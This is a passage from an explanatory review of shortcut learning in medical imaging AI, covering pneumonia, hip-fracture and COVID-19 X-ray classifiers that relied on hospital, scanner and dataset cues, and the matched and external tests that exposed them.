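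0.931 = 0.737*x* + (0.182 × 0.805) + (0.065 × 0.733) + 0.016*y*.

The two within-hospital terms add up to 0.194, so *x* would have to be about 0.978 if *y* were 1, and almost exactly 1 if *y* were 0. The paper reports neither *x* nor *y*, and I calculated these values from rounded figures, but there is little room for error. The model correctly ordered at least about 97.8% of the most common type of pair, but only 80.5% of pairs in which both patients were from Mount Sinai.

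That alone doesn't prove that the model used the hospital. Mount Sinai's patients were mostly sick inpatients, so its pneumonia cases may have been easy to tell from healthy people at the NIH. The two single-hospital models provide a check, because neither could have learned from its training data that pneumonia was more common at one hospital than at the other. On the joint test set, the Mount Sinai model had an AUC of 0.862 and the NIH model 0.773. By the same calculation, the Mount Sinai model ordered 89–91% of these pairs correctly and the NIH model 79–81%, so many of the pairs were easy for other reasons. Training on both hospitals raised the figure to about 98% or more, but the AUC hardly changed within Mount Sinai (0.802 to 0.805) and fell slightly within the NIH (0.750 to 0.733). If the extra images had mainly taught the model more about lungs, the AUCs within each hospital should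 have risen too.

The loss of cross-hospital pairs can also explain the joint model's entire fall to 0.815 at Indiana, where every pair consists of two Indiana patients. Those easier pairs made up 74% of the joint test. Within the two training hospitals, the model's average score was 0.786 weighting the hospitals by their number of pairs, or 0.769 weighting them equally, both below its Indiana score. The model could still have been somewhat worse at reading lungs in Indiana, since the estimate there is imprecise and Indiana's outpatients may have been easier to rank.

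Statisticians argued for scoring models within hospitals before anyone applied neural networks to this problem. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argued that when doctors decide whom to treat within one centre, the useful measure is how well a model ranks that centre's own patients. In their data on 2,081 people with brain injuries at 35 European centres, the average of the centres' scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how they weighted the centres. A single average can therefore mislead too, so it seems better to publish each hospital's score alongside it.

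### When a shortcut does harm

A cue that identifies the hospital can inflate a model's performance on a pooled test set without changing how the model ranks patients within any one hospital. If the model adds the same amount to every patient's score at a hospital, the order of those patients stays the same, and so does the AUC within that hospital. The predicted probabilities can still be badly wrong, and a threshold chosen on the pooled data can flag far too many or too few patients there.

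The ranking gets worse when the cue varies among the patients being ranked and its link to disease has changed. For example, some Indiana films might have contrast similar to Mount Sinai's and get higher scores whatever the lungs look like. A network may also learn less about lungs because it can already predict so many of its training labels from the hospital. Either effect could explain the apparent fall at Indiana across the engineered cohorts.

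A shortcut can also cause harm where its link to disease still holds, if the patients who matter most lack the cue. Untreated patients, for example, lack a chest drain. The AUC is a poor guide to this harm because such patients may be few. In the joint pneumonia test, ranking by hospital puts every NIH patient with pneumonia below every healthy Mount Sinai patient, but these pairs are only 1.6% of the total, so a model could get all of them wrong and lose just 0.016 in AUC. In 92 of the 108 two-hospital comparisons by Compton and colleagues, the group with the worst accuracy was one that the hospital rule would misclassify.

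An external test can miss this kind of harm too, because bedside films and chest drains are associated with illness at other hospitals as well. Suppose 80% of the diseased patients at a new hospital and 40% of the healthy ones have bedside films. By the formula above, a model that recognised only the type of film would have an AUC of 0.70 there. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* therefore cautions that an external test alone may be insufficient. Scoring bedside films separately from the rest would remove the advantage of recognising film type, provided someone had recorded the type of each film.

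Most studies do not include an external test. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images and could confirm independent external validation in only 173 (24.5%).

### Why networks favour the easy cue

The data make the hospital useful for prediction, but a network could in principle combine it with everything visible in the lungs. Simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions, makes that less likely. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) demonstrated an extreme form of this bias. When a simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label perfectly, networks of many designs relied only on the simple one, and changing the complex ones did not affect their output. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural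 Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

Hospital cues rarely predict disease perfectly, but a model can still favor an easy cue over a more reliable one. In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), a model favored an easy feature with a predictivity of 0.8 over a harder one with 0.9. The harder feature depended on a combination of inputs, none of which was informative alone. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) calls this ease "availability". In its tests on pictures of birds against land or water, networks relied on the background more than an ideal classifier would, given how well the background predicted the type of bird.

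Networks don't always ignore the complex feature, though. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found that when a simple feature works only for some groups of cases, networks also keep using complex features, rather like a decision tree with several levels. The joint pneumonia model fits this description better than the extreme one. It must have used something in the image besides signs of the hospital, because otherwise its AUC within each hospital would have been 0.5.

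Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which cue wins. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the labels, measured in bits. Each rule has a fixed cost, *L*, for describing the rule itself, and a cost per image, *D*, for recording what its predictions leave uncertain. With *N* training images the total is *L* + *ND*, so a complex rule overtakes a simple one only when

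*N* > (*L*<sub>complex</sub> − *L*<sub>simple</sub>) / (*D*<sub>simple</sub> − *D*<sub>complex</sub>).

In an invented example, a rule based on the marker takes 1,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.3 bits per image to encode the labels, while a rule based on the lungs takes 11,000 bits and leaves 0.1 per image. The lung rule gives the shorter total description once there are more than 50,000 images. If the films are shrunk until faint signs of pneumonia blur but the marker is still legible, the lung rule might leave 0.2 bits per image, and it would then need more than 100,000 images.

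Having few positive cases has a similar effect. At the NIH, where only 1.2% of images show pneumonia, knowing the prevalence alone leaves 0.094 bits of uncertainty per image. Even a perfect lung rule could not save more than that, so recovering an extra 10,000 bits would take at least 106,000 images. At Mount Sinai's overall prevalence of 34.2%, it would take about 11,000.

In this theory, more data does not fully solve the problem. With enough images, the best rule identifies which environment an image came from and adjusts its prediction, as in the Bayes calculation at the start of this section. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a middle range in which a network has enough data to stop using crude shortcuts but too little to make identifying the environment worthwhile. Their networks switched cues as the theory predicted, but the images were handwritten digits with added colours and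 watermarks, and no one has measured the description length of a hospital's signature. The middle range exists only if the environment is hard to identify, and in chest X-rays it seems to be easy. Even from the tiny central patches that Compton and colleagues cut out, a network picked the right one of the four collections 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

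## Hip-fracture radiographs matched by patient, scanner and workflow

A shortcut can also develop within a single hospital system, because different patients go to different departments and machines. Badgeley and colleagues looked for one in 23,602 hip radiographs taken at Mount Sinai between 2008 and 2016, from 9,024 patients and 12 machines. Of these radiographs, 779 (3%) had a fracture label. The researchers trained one fracture model and varied the patients they tested it on, whereas Zech and colleagues had varied the training data in their pneumonia experiment.

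After 45 images were excluded, the training set had 17,587 images, including 572 with fractures, and the test set had 5,970, including 207 with fractures. All of a patient's images were in the same set.

### Twenty predictions from one radiograph

The researchers trained a separate model for each of 20 targets. One was fracture, and five were patient traits: age, sex, body mass index (BMI), pain and a recent fall. The other 14 were hospital process variables, such as the scanner used and the wait for the image. They turned each target into a yes-or-no question, for example by splitting ages at the median.

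All 20 models did better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for identifying the scanner model, 0.98 for its manufacturer, 0.79 for the priority of the order and 0.78 for fracture. The perfect score is less impressive because the task was only to tell the two most common scanners apart. An urgent order leaves no mark of its own on an X-ray, so the priority predictions presumably relied on other things, such as the machine or the patient's age.

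Like the hospital-identification test in the pneumonia study, these scores show only that the images contained the information. The researchers needed a different test to find out whether the fracture model used it.

### Building a matched test set

The researchers borrowed matching from epidemiology. In a matched test set, the healthy cases, called controls, resemble the diseased ones in chosen variables. If the controls came from the same scanners as the fracture patients, in the same proportions, a model could gain nothing by recognising the scanner and would have to detect the fracture.

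Matching on several variables at once requires a measure of how similar two patients are. Badgeley and colleagues used Gower's dissimilarity, which is the average of the differences between two patients across all the variables. For a number such as age, the difference is the gap between the two values divided by the full range in the data. For a category such as the scanner, the difference is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they are not. In the invented example below, ages span 80 years and BMI spans 40 units.

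| | Fractured patient | Control 1 | Control 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | female | female | female |
| Age | 82 | 80 | 70 |
| BMI | 22 | 24 | 28 |
| Recent fall | yes | yes | yes |
| Pain reported | no | no | no |
| Order | priority | routine | priority |
| Scanner | A | B | A |
| Dissimilarity on the five patient traits | | 0.015 | 0.060 |
| Dissimilarity on all seven variables | | 0.296 | 0.043 |

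Control 1 is the closer match on patient traits alone, but control 2 is much closer when the comparison also includes the order and the scanner. The researchers calculated the dissimilarity between every fracture case and every possible control. They then took the fracture cases one at a time, matched each to its nearest control, and removed that control from the pool.

They matched on three lists of variables: age and sex; all five patient traits; and those traits plus the process variables that staff knew when taking the image. They also drew one set of controls at random, to check whether shrinking the test set changed the result by itself. Every set contains the same 207 fracture images.

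| Test set | Images | Patients | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 2,256 | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 74% | 74% |
| Random controls | 416 | 275 | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 75% | 77% |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 252 | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 78% | 66% |
| Matched on all patient traits | 416 | 217 | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 75% | 55% |
| Matched on patient traits and process variables | 411 | 186 | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 74% | 37% |

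Matching on age and sex made almost no difference to the AUC (P = 0.65), so a team that matched only on those traits would have missed the problem. Matching on all the patient traits lowered the AUC significantly (P = 0.003), and adding the process variables reduced it to about chance.

In Badgeley and colleagues' preprint, the model's sensitivity hardly changed across test sets, because the fracture images were the same and the thresholds were nearly the same. Its specificity fell when the controls were matched to the fracture patients. With a threshold of 0.033, the model raised a false alarm on 26% of the fracture-free images in the full test set and 63% of those in the fully matched set. It was giving high scores to people whose records resembled those of fracture patients, whether or not they had a broken bone.

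This is much better evidence that the model used these variables than the scanner predictions are, although it doesn't identify which one the model relied on. Matching on falls and pain also happened to even out the odds of fracture on the two busiest scanners, so the scanner may account for part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67. The researchers thought this was consistent with staff sending patients with different symptoms to different scanners.

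### What the records predicted without the image

Badgeley and colleagues also predicted fractures from the records alone. Process variables, such as order details, gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for patient traits and 0.78 for the image. Adding the image to the process variables did not improve the predictions (P = 0.97).

Another comparison in the study suggests that the image did contain new information. Patient traits and process variables together had an AUC of 0.87, and adding the image raised it to 0.91. Oddly, the combined records scored lower than the process variables alone, so part of the improvement may come from how the researchers fitted the models or filled in missing entries. But Badgeley and colleagues also report in their preprint the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a model puts true fractures at the very top of its ranking. Adding the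 image raised this area from 0.14 to 0.40, compared with about 0.03 for chance.

The extra information could be real signs of a fracture, or it could be something the records only partly capture. For instance, the department was missing for 8,005 images, and the model may have been able to infer it from the pixels.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor who consults a fracture model usually knows the patient's age and whether the patient has fallen. If the model's score reflects the same facts, a doctor who treats the score as independent evidence counts those facts twice.

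Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture, and a recent fall triples the odds. For a patient who has fallen, the doctor should put the probability at 8.5%. Now suppose the model has detected only signs that go with falls, and its score also seems to triple the odds. The doctor then raises the probability to 22%, although the X-ray has added no new information. The opposite error may be more dangerous. A model might give a low score because the patient looks young, and the doctor might therefore skip the MRI scan that can find a break an X-ray misses.

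Badgeley and colleagues simulated such a doctor with naive Bayes, which combines sources of evidence as if they were independent. They compared it with a joint model trained on all the evidence at once, which could learn how much the sources overlapped.

| Records available | Records alone | With the image, as independent evidence | With the image, in a joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient traits | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
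| Patient traits and process variables | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The simulated doctor did worse than the joint model in both cases (P = 0.01 and P = 0.004), but better than with the records alone. The harm to decisions about scans or surgery could be greater than an AUC difference of 0.01 or 0.02 suggests, because AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, while double counting mainly makes the probabilities too extreme.

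Real doctors also look at the X-ray themselves. In 2026, *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* reported that a commercial tool raised the mean sensitivity of eight junior doctors from 0.89 to 0.94 on 246 hip examinations. Such tools can help, but a rise in sensitivity can't show whether the doctors allowed for evidence they already had.

Badgeley and colleagues argue that the overlap would not matter if a model worked entirely on its own, because it could then benefit from any information available. That seems right only while the process variables remain associated with fracture. If the hospital replaced a scanner or moved its emergency patients to another machine, the model could suddenly become less accurate without anyone changing it.

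### An Australian model that passed the same test

Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, reported an AUC of 0.994 for a model they trained at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Badgeley and colleagues, whose team included two of that model's developers, repeated their own matching procedure on the Adelaide model's test results. The AUC was 0.99 with either random or fully matched controls (P = 0.14). A hip-fracture model can evidently perform well without the cues that the Mount Sinai model relied on, but the two projects differed in almost every respect.

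| | Mount Sinai | Adelaide |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 17,587 | 45,492 |
| Fracture rate in training | 3% | about 12% |
| Input | whole radiograph, 299 × 299 pixels | area around the joint, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| Labels | software reading the reports | surgical records and reports, with a radiologist's corrections |
| Network | pretrained on everyday photographs | trained from scratch on hips |
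| Test patients | emergency, inpatient and outpatient | emergency only |

Gale and colleagues used a small network to find the neck of the thigh bone and crop the image around it. This removed much of the film's edge, where markers and lettering usually are, without losing resolution. The original images were more than 3,000 pixels across. Shrinking a whole image to 299 pixels would leave the cropped area only about 100 pixels wide, and a fine fracture line could easily disappear. They also excluded hips with metal implants, which removed an obvious sign of earlier treatment.

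Their labels were also far better. The initial labels, taken from hospital records, were about 95% accurate. They trained a model on these labels, and a radiologist reviewed the cases where the model found a fracture but the label did not, because most of the errors were fractures that the records had missed. After several rounds and a final check of cases labelled as fractures where the model found none, the labels were more than 99.9% accurate, and the radiologist had reviewed only 3,371 cases. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted a fracture anywhere in the image as positive and a report that mentioned no fracture as negative.

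No one has varied these differences one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Gale and colleagues tried pretrained networks that needed smaller images, and the AUC was only 0.035 lower. Pretraining and low resolution therefore seem unlikely to account for most of the gap between 0.99 and 0.78, at least for networks given images of the hip alone. The cropping, the number of fractures, the labels and the way the researchers used the pretrained network could all contribute to the rest.

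The matching was also a weaker test in Adelaide, because fewer variables were available and they were less strongly associated with fracture. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, note that the Adelaide data did not include the exact models of the X-ray equipment. Matching on the variable that the Mount Sinai features had encoded best was therefore impossible. Even so, a shortcut is unlikely to explain the AUC of 0.99 in Adelaide. The process variables reached only 0.89 at Mount Sinai, and a model that relied on similar cues in Adelaide could not have scored 0.99 unless those cues predicted fracture far better there.

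### Ten numbers for each radiograph

Badgeley and colleagues classified fractures with logistic regression, a simple formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, although they presented their result as a finding about deep learning. The inputs came from Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. The researchers removed its last layer and ran each radiograph through the rest, which gave 2,048 numbers per image. They then reduced these to ten using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most. The ten components kept 68% of the variation.

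This procedure ignores which images show a fracture. The scanner affects the whole image and so produces a lot of variation. It was the best predictor of eight of the ten components and explained 59% of the variation in the first. A fracture occupies a small part of the image and was present in only 3% of cases. The researchers had also averaged the network's features over the whole image, which would further weaken a local sign. If those features contained any information about the fracture, much of it was probably in the 32% of variation that the researchers discarded.

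The classifier therefore had little chance to learn what a fracture looks like. In the pneumonia study, training could adjust the network, so it could in principle have learned more about the lungs and less about the hospital. In the hip-fracture study, the pretrained features were fixed, and the researchers' compression favoured information about the scanner before the classifier was trained on any labels. These two choices are enough to explain the result without simplicity bias.

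The study shows that a model with little or no ability to detect fractures can reach an AUC of 0.78 on an ordinary test set, and that a matched test can expose this. It leaves open whether a network trained fully on the same radiographs would behave the same way. Badgeley and colleagues acknowledge that the compression lost detail, and explain that they wanted to train and compare many models quickly. The obvious next experiment would be to train a whole network on those images and test it on the same matched sets. That network might still fail, since the researchers thought their model may have relied on other cues partly because they had only 572 fractures.

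### Whether matching can correct too much

Matching can also make a useful model look worse than it is. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns that matching makes controls resemble cases in everything associated with the matched variables, which can hide real differences. A broken hip often leaves the leg short and turned outwards, and a doctor who sees this will order an urgent X-ray. The leg's position is a sign of fracture and may show on the film. Controls with urgent orders are also more likely to have a leg that looks injured, so matching on priority could understate the performance of a model that uses this sign.

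Even without this problem, the AUC for a matched set can understate how well a model detects fractures. If a model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a fracture adds 1 to the score, the AUC among patients from the same scanner is 0.76. If each scanner also adds a constant to all its patients' scores, and these constants have a standard deviation of 2, the AUC for the whole matched set is only 0.62, although the model detects fractures just as well within each scanner. Matching prevents the constants from helping the model but doesn't remove them from the scores, so a healthy patient from a high-scoring scanner will often rank above a fractured patient from a low-scoring one.

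For this reason, *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* calls adjustment for the matched variables essential. *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve* makes the same point about imaging tests and proposes a way to adjust. Like scoring a model within each hospital, adjustment compares patients who are alike. The simplest version at Mount Sinai would be to count how often fractured patients scored higher than their own matched controls. Badgeley and colleagues instead calculated an ordinary AUC over the whole matched set.

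Adjustment would be unlikely to make the study's model perform well. In the example above, the scanner constants would need a standard deviation of about 14 to lower the AUC from 0.76 to 0.52. Smaller constants could hide a weak ability, though. If the AUC within each scanner were 0.60, constants with a standard deviation of 2 would lower the overall AUC to about 0.55, which is inside the study's confidence interval.

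The matched controls may also have been harder to read, since they were older than the average patient. In Adelaide, however, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that five radiologists had an AUC of 0.969 overall and 0.967 for patients over 80. Age alone is therefore unlikely to reduce a competent reader's performance to chance.

Some controls in the fully matched set may have been follow-up films of people who had broken a hip. The set had almost as many images as the random one but only 186 patients, compared with 275. Films of the same person match on age, sex and weight, so a search for near matches will tend to pick several from one patient. The labelling software looked for acute fractures, so it might have labelled a healing break as negative, and a model that detected the break would have been marked wrong. The published figures don't show how often this happened, if it did. The confidence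 interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats images as independent even when they come from the same patient.

According to *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies*, matching on a variable linked to both the disease and the measurement under study biases the estimate of their association towards no effect, but choosing controls at random produces a larger bias the other way. By analogy, the unmatched score of 0.78 probably overstates the Mount Sinai model's performance, and the matched score of 0.52 probably understates it somewhat. As Huang (2016) explains in *Evaluating and comparing biomarkers*, ignoring how researchers selected their controls can also bias estimates of accuracy in the wider population. The full test set is therefore a better guide to how the model would rank Mount Sinai's patients, while the matched set is a better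 guide to what the model adds to the information in their records.

### Later tests of hip-fracture models

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues later tested the Adelaide model on 81 hips from Stanford, 40 of them fractured. They excluded images with patient information printed on them, which also removed some lettering that a network might have used. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly below the 0.994 in Adelaide, so the features the model relied on were also present in the Stanford images.

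A threshold of 0.62 gave a sensitivity of 95.5% in Adelaide but 75.0% at Stanford, where the model missed ten of the 40 fractures. The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001 to bring the sensitivity back above 95%. The model still ranked most fractured hips above healthy ones, but some of them now had scores close to zero. The researchers thought this would make the system unusable at Stanford unless someone first reset the threshold with local cases. A difference in equipment or image processing could have caused the shift, but the study did not test for one.

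The same team audited the model, deliberately searching for its worst mistakes. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) describes the method, which includes reviewing errors, testing subgroups and trying to make the model fail. A radiologist reviewed the errors in 400 Adelaide images and noticed that patients with abnormal bones were over-represented. The model was wrong in three of the six cases with Paget's disease or a badly deformed hip, compared with 2.5% of all cases. It also missed one fracture in which the bone was plainly out of place. These are failures to read the anatomy and can be explained without a scanner effect. The audit could not compare scanners because it lacked equipment data.

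More recent studies have generally compared hospitals or types of injury. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) tested a commercial product on 642 patients from several centres and found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 86%, but the specificity was only 29% among patients with old fractures. AuntMinnie's *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures* describes OccuNet, which its developers first trained to handle simulated cable shadows, motion blur and overexposure. It had an AUC of 0.99 on 1,766 patients from four hospitals, but 760 of them were in the internal test set, so the pooled figure is only partly external.

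Another commercial tool had similar results at hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, with overall sensitivities of 80% to 86%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026). Sensitivity varied more for wrists and hands, at 75% in one hospital and 91% to 94% in the others. An earlier presentation of the work included too few hips for this comparison, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* (2025).

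Developers without scanner data can still check how well the records alone predict the label. *Reliability- and Anatomy-Consistency-Aware Multimodal Learning for Robust Fracture Classification from Bangladeshi Radiographs* (2026) did this for a model that combines X-rays of various bones with age, sex, body part and side. Body part was the strongest predictor in the records. The researchers warned that it could encode how common each class was and inflate the apparent benefit of adding records to the image, so they also ran the model without it. They had no external test. They also had no patient identifiers, so films of the same person may have been in both the training and test data.

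## Audits of COVID-19 detectors trained on separate sources of X-rays

The hospital or scanner was only correlated with disease in the pneumonia and hip-fracture data, but the source of an X-ray fully determined its label in the data that many developers used for COVID-19 in 2020. Few X-rays of the new disease were public, so developers took their positive images from a collection of recent cases and their negative images from an older collection. A network could therefore classify the images correctly just by telling the two collections apart.

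*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, an audit by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington, calls this worst-case confounding. All the diseased images come from one source (*a* = 1) and none of the healthy ones do (*b* = 0), so the formula for ranking by hospital gives an AUC of 1.0. A network that relied on the source alone would make no mistakes in training, whereas even in the most lopsided cohort of Zech and colleagues, it would have been wrong about most patients at the high-prevalence hospital.

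The usual remedies also fail when no healthy patient shares a source with a diseased one. Researchers can't build a matched test set like the one for hip fractures, and unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network to ignore whatever distinguishes the sources, would train it to ignore the disease too.

### Rebuilding a typical detector

DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that developers had mostly published instructions for making their detectors instead of the trained models. Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce different models. He and his colleagues therefore built a model that resembled those in dozens of studies and audited hundreds of versions of it.

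Their main network was DenseNet-121, which several published detectors had also used, pretrained on everyday photographs. They trained it on two datasets. The first imitated the data behind the most popular detectors. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection taken largely from journal figures and websites, and its negatives from the NIH. For the second, they wanted more similar sources, so they took negatives from PadChest and positives from BIMCV-COVID-19+. Both collections come from the Valencia region of Spain, and one research team helped to publish both.

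| | GitHub-COVID | NIH | BIMCV-COVID-19+ | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | NIH-based | NIH-based | Valencian | Valencian |
| X-rays | 408 | 112,120 | 1,596 | 96,270 |
| With COVID-19 | 312 | 0 | 1,596 | 0 |
| Front-to-back (AP) films | 26.0% | 40.0% | 58.1% | 4.7% |
| Mean age | 57.0 | 46.9 | 61.2 | 65.5 |
| Women | 35.8% | 43.5% | 43.2% | 50.9% |

GitHub-COVID included 96 films without COVID-19, so an image's source does not perfectly predict its label in the NIH-based dataset. Ranking the images by source alone would still give an AUC of 0.9996.

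In the October 2020 preprint, models trained on the NIH-based dataset had an average AUC of 0.992 on internal tests and 0.76 on the Valencian images. Models trained on the Valencian dataset averaged 0.995 internally and 0.70 on the NIH-based images. DeGrave and colleagues say the first drop halved the model's performance, which is about right if performance means the AUC's excess over 0.5, the value expected by chance. By the same measure, the models trained on the Valencian dataset lost 60%.

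The researchers had expected the Valencian data to contain fewer shortcuts. But all the positive images came from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which was collected at several hospitals, and all the negative images came from PadChest, which was collected at one hospital at a different time. Using collections from the same region evidently gives little protection against shortcuts under those conditions. The experiment did not test data in which each hospital supplies both positive and negative images.

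The team considered other reasons for the drops. Network size did not explain them, because simpler networks did no better on external images. Labels were a more serious concern, because journal figures tend to show visible disease, while the Valencian labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a clear X-ray. When the researchers counted a Valencian X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the external AUC of models trained on the Valencian data rose from 0.70 to 0.74, which was within the variation between training runs. They did not run this check on models trained on the NIH-based data, whose external score of 0.76 may partly reflect infected patients with clear X-rays.

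### Markers, edges and shoulders

DeGrave and colleagues first used heat maps to find out which cues the models relied on. Their method gradually blends a COVID-negative reference image into the image under study and adds up how strongly the model's output responds to each pixel along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on their figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Because heat maps can mislead, the researchers checked them by replacing the most highlighted tenth of the pixels in 100 images. This changed the output more than replacing random pixels did.

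They then trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to convert images of one kind into another without matched pairs. One network turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, another did the reverse, and two more were trained to distinguish converted images from real ones. Converting an image and then converting it back also had to reproduce the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The system made the lungs cloudier when converting negative X-rays to positive and clearer when doing the reverse, as a radiologist would expect. But it also added and removed markers and lettering and changed the brightness of the borders.

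The COVID-19 detectors nearly always assigned the converted images to the opposite class. For the NIH-based data, their AUC fell from 0.991 on the original images to 0.14 on the converted ones, far below chance. The detectors must therefore have relied on features that the CycleGAN changed. But the CycleGAN changed lungs and markers together, so this result can't show which of them mattered.

Editing one feature at a time gives better evidence. The researchers swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film. This raised the model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative film from about one in a million to almost exactly 50%. It lowered the probability for the positive film from 99.995% to 98.7%, a large drop in the odds. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive film's score as much as swapping the markers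 did, and only about four raised the negative film's score as much.

In another pair, where the heat maps had not highlighted the markers, swapping them had no more effect than swapping random patches. So the model used the markers in some images but not others. The edits cover only a handful of films, too few to show how often a marker decided the result.

### Patient position and projection

The patient's shoulders tended to reach the top edge of the image in the positive collections and to sit slightly lower in the negative ones. DeGrave and colleagues took an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19 and copied the shoulders and collarbones into the top corners of the same image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about 0.0013% to 0.8%, a far larger increase than most random patches produced, and a second X-ray gave a similar result. The model responded to the position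 of the shoulders, although it would still have called both patients healthy.

The researchers had already excluded X-rays of patients lying down, which can give a model a stronger cue. According to MIT Technology Review (2021), a Cambridge group that included Derek Driggs trained a model on X-rays of patients both lying down and standing, and it learned to predict serious illness from the patient's position.

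Projection can act as a cue even when every patient is upright. In the Valencian data, 58.1% of the positive films were taken from front to back, compared with 4.7% of the negative ones. Calling every front-to-back film positive would give an AUC of 0.77 on these data while using no information from the lungs. In the NIH-based data, front-to-back films were more common in the negative collection, so the same rule would do worse than chance.

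DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from signs of COVID-19, partly because networks could also recognise projection and sex at new hospitals, with AUCs of about 0.95 or more. The published figures give limited support for attributing the detectors' performance at new hospitals to these two cues. The association between projection and COVID-19 was reversed between the two datasets, as was the association with age, so a model that had learned either cue from one dataset would tend to do worse on the other. Men were more common among the positives in both, but ranking patients by sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.54. Shoulder height is a better candidate because it differed in the same direction in both datasets. The share of performance that came from the lungs remains uncertain, since some cues could have raised the external scores while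 others lowered them.

### Children as healthy controls

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 61 studies it examined in detail, 16 used a public collection of pneumonia X-rays as controls, commonly without mentioning that its patients were aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, whose chests differ in size and shape from a small child's, so a network could separate the groups without learning anything about either disease.

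MIT Technology Review states that the resulting models learned to identify children instead of COVID-19. The review of these models describes them only as likely to overperform. It bases this on the make-up of the data, not on tests of whether each model used age. Still, a high internal score on such data is no evidence that a model detects COVID-19.

Developers often did not know what their data contained. In *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognostication*, Driggs, Selby and colleagues describe what they call "Frankenstein datasets", public datasets assembled from other public datasets and released under new names. A team could train on one and test on another without realising that both contained the same images. One study in the review did this and presented it as an external test.

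### How many published models were usable

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 and found none describing a model of potential clinical use.

| Stage of the review | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant title or abstract | 415 |
| Eligible after reading the full text | 319 |
| Methods documented well enough for detailed review | 61 |
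| Judged to be of potential clinical use | 0 |

The number reviewed in detail is 62 in the journal version, according to Radiology Business' *Of 300-plus imaging-based AI models for COVID-19 diagnosis, zero suitable*.

Most of the more than 2,000 papers excluded in the table were off topic, so the total is not a count of failed detectors. Another 258 were excluded because they left out details needed to reproduce the work, such as how they prepared the images or chose the final model. The reviewers stress that excluding these papers was not a judgement on the quality of their models.

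Of the 61 that remained, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the risk for the other seven was unclear. Only 13 reported an external test. The review does not count the models that relied on shortcuts, because shortcuts were one of several problems, along with small samples and poorly chosen performance measures. It suggests running the detector on X-rays from before the pandemic, when every positive result must be a false alarm, an easy check that few developers had made.

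### COVID-Net and its use in hospitals

The best-known of these detectors was COVID-Net, which the University of Waterloo and DarwinAI, a Canadian startup, released in March 2020. The University of Waterloo's *Researchers use open-source software to improve COVID-19 screening with AI* presented it as a supplement to laboratory tests, which were then in short supply. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020), in *COVID-Net*, cited early findings that COVID-19 patients had characteristic abnormalities on their X-rays, so a network had a real signal to learn. The training collection, COVIDx, drew on several sources. It had nearly 6,000 X-rays from 2,800 patients at release, according to VentureBeat (2020).

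The developers warned from the start that the software was "by no means a production-ready solution", as Datanami's *DarwinAI Unleashes COVID-Net* (2020) reported. DarwinAI later announced a partnership with the software company Red Hat to speed up COVID-Net's deployment to hospitals, with help from a research group at Boston Children's Hospital.

It is unclear how widely hospitals used these detectors on patients. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, reported evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net but could not establish whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of the models he had studied was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors normally relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. But Datanami reported that 34 Chinese hospitals had deployed another tool, from the Beijing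 company Infervision, which had helped to examine more than 32,000 patients.

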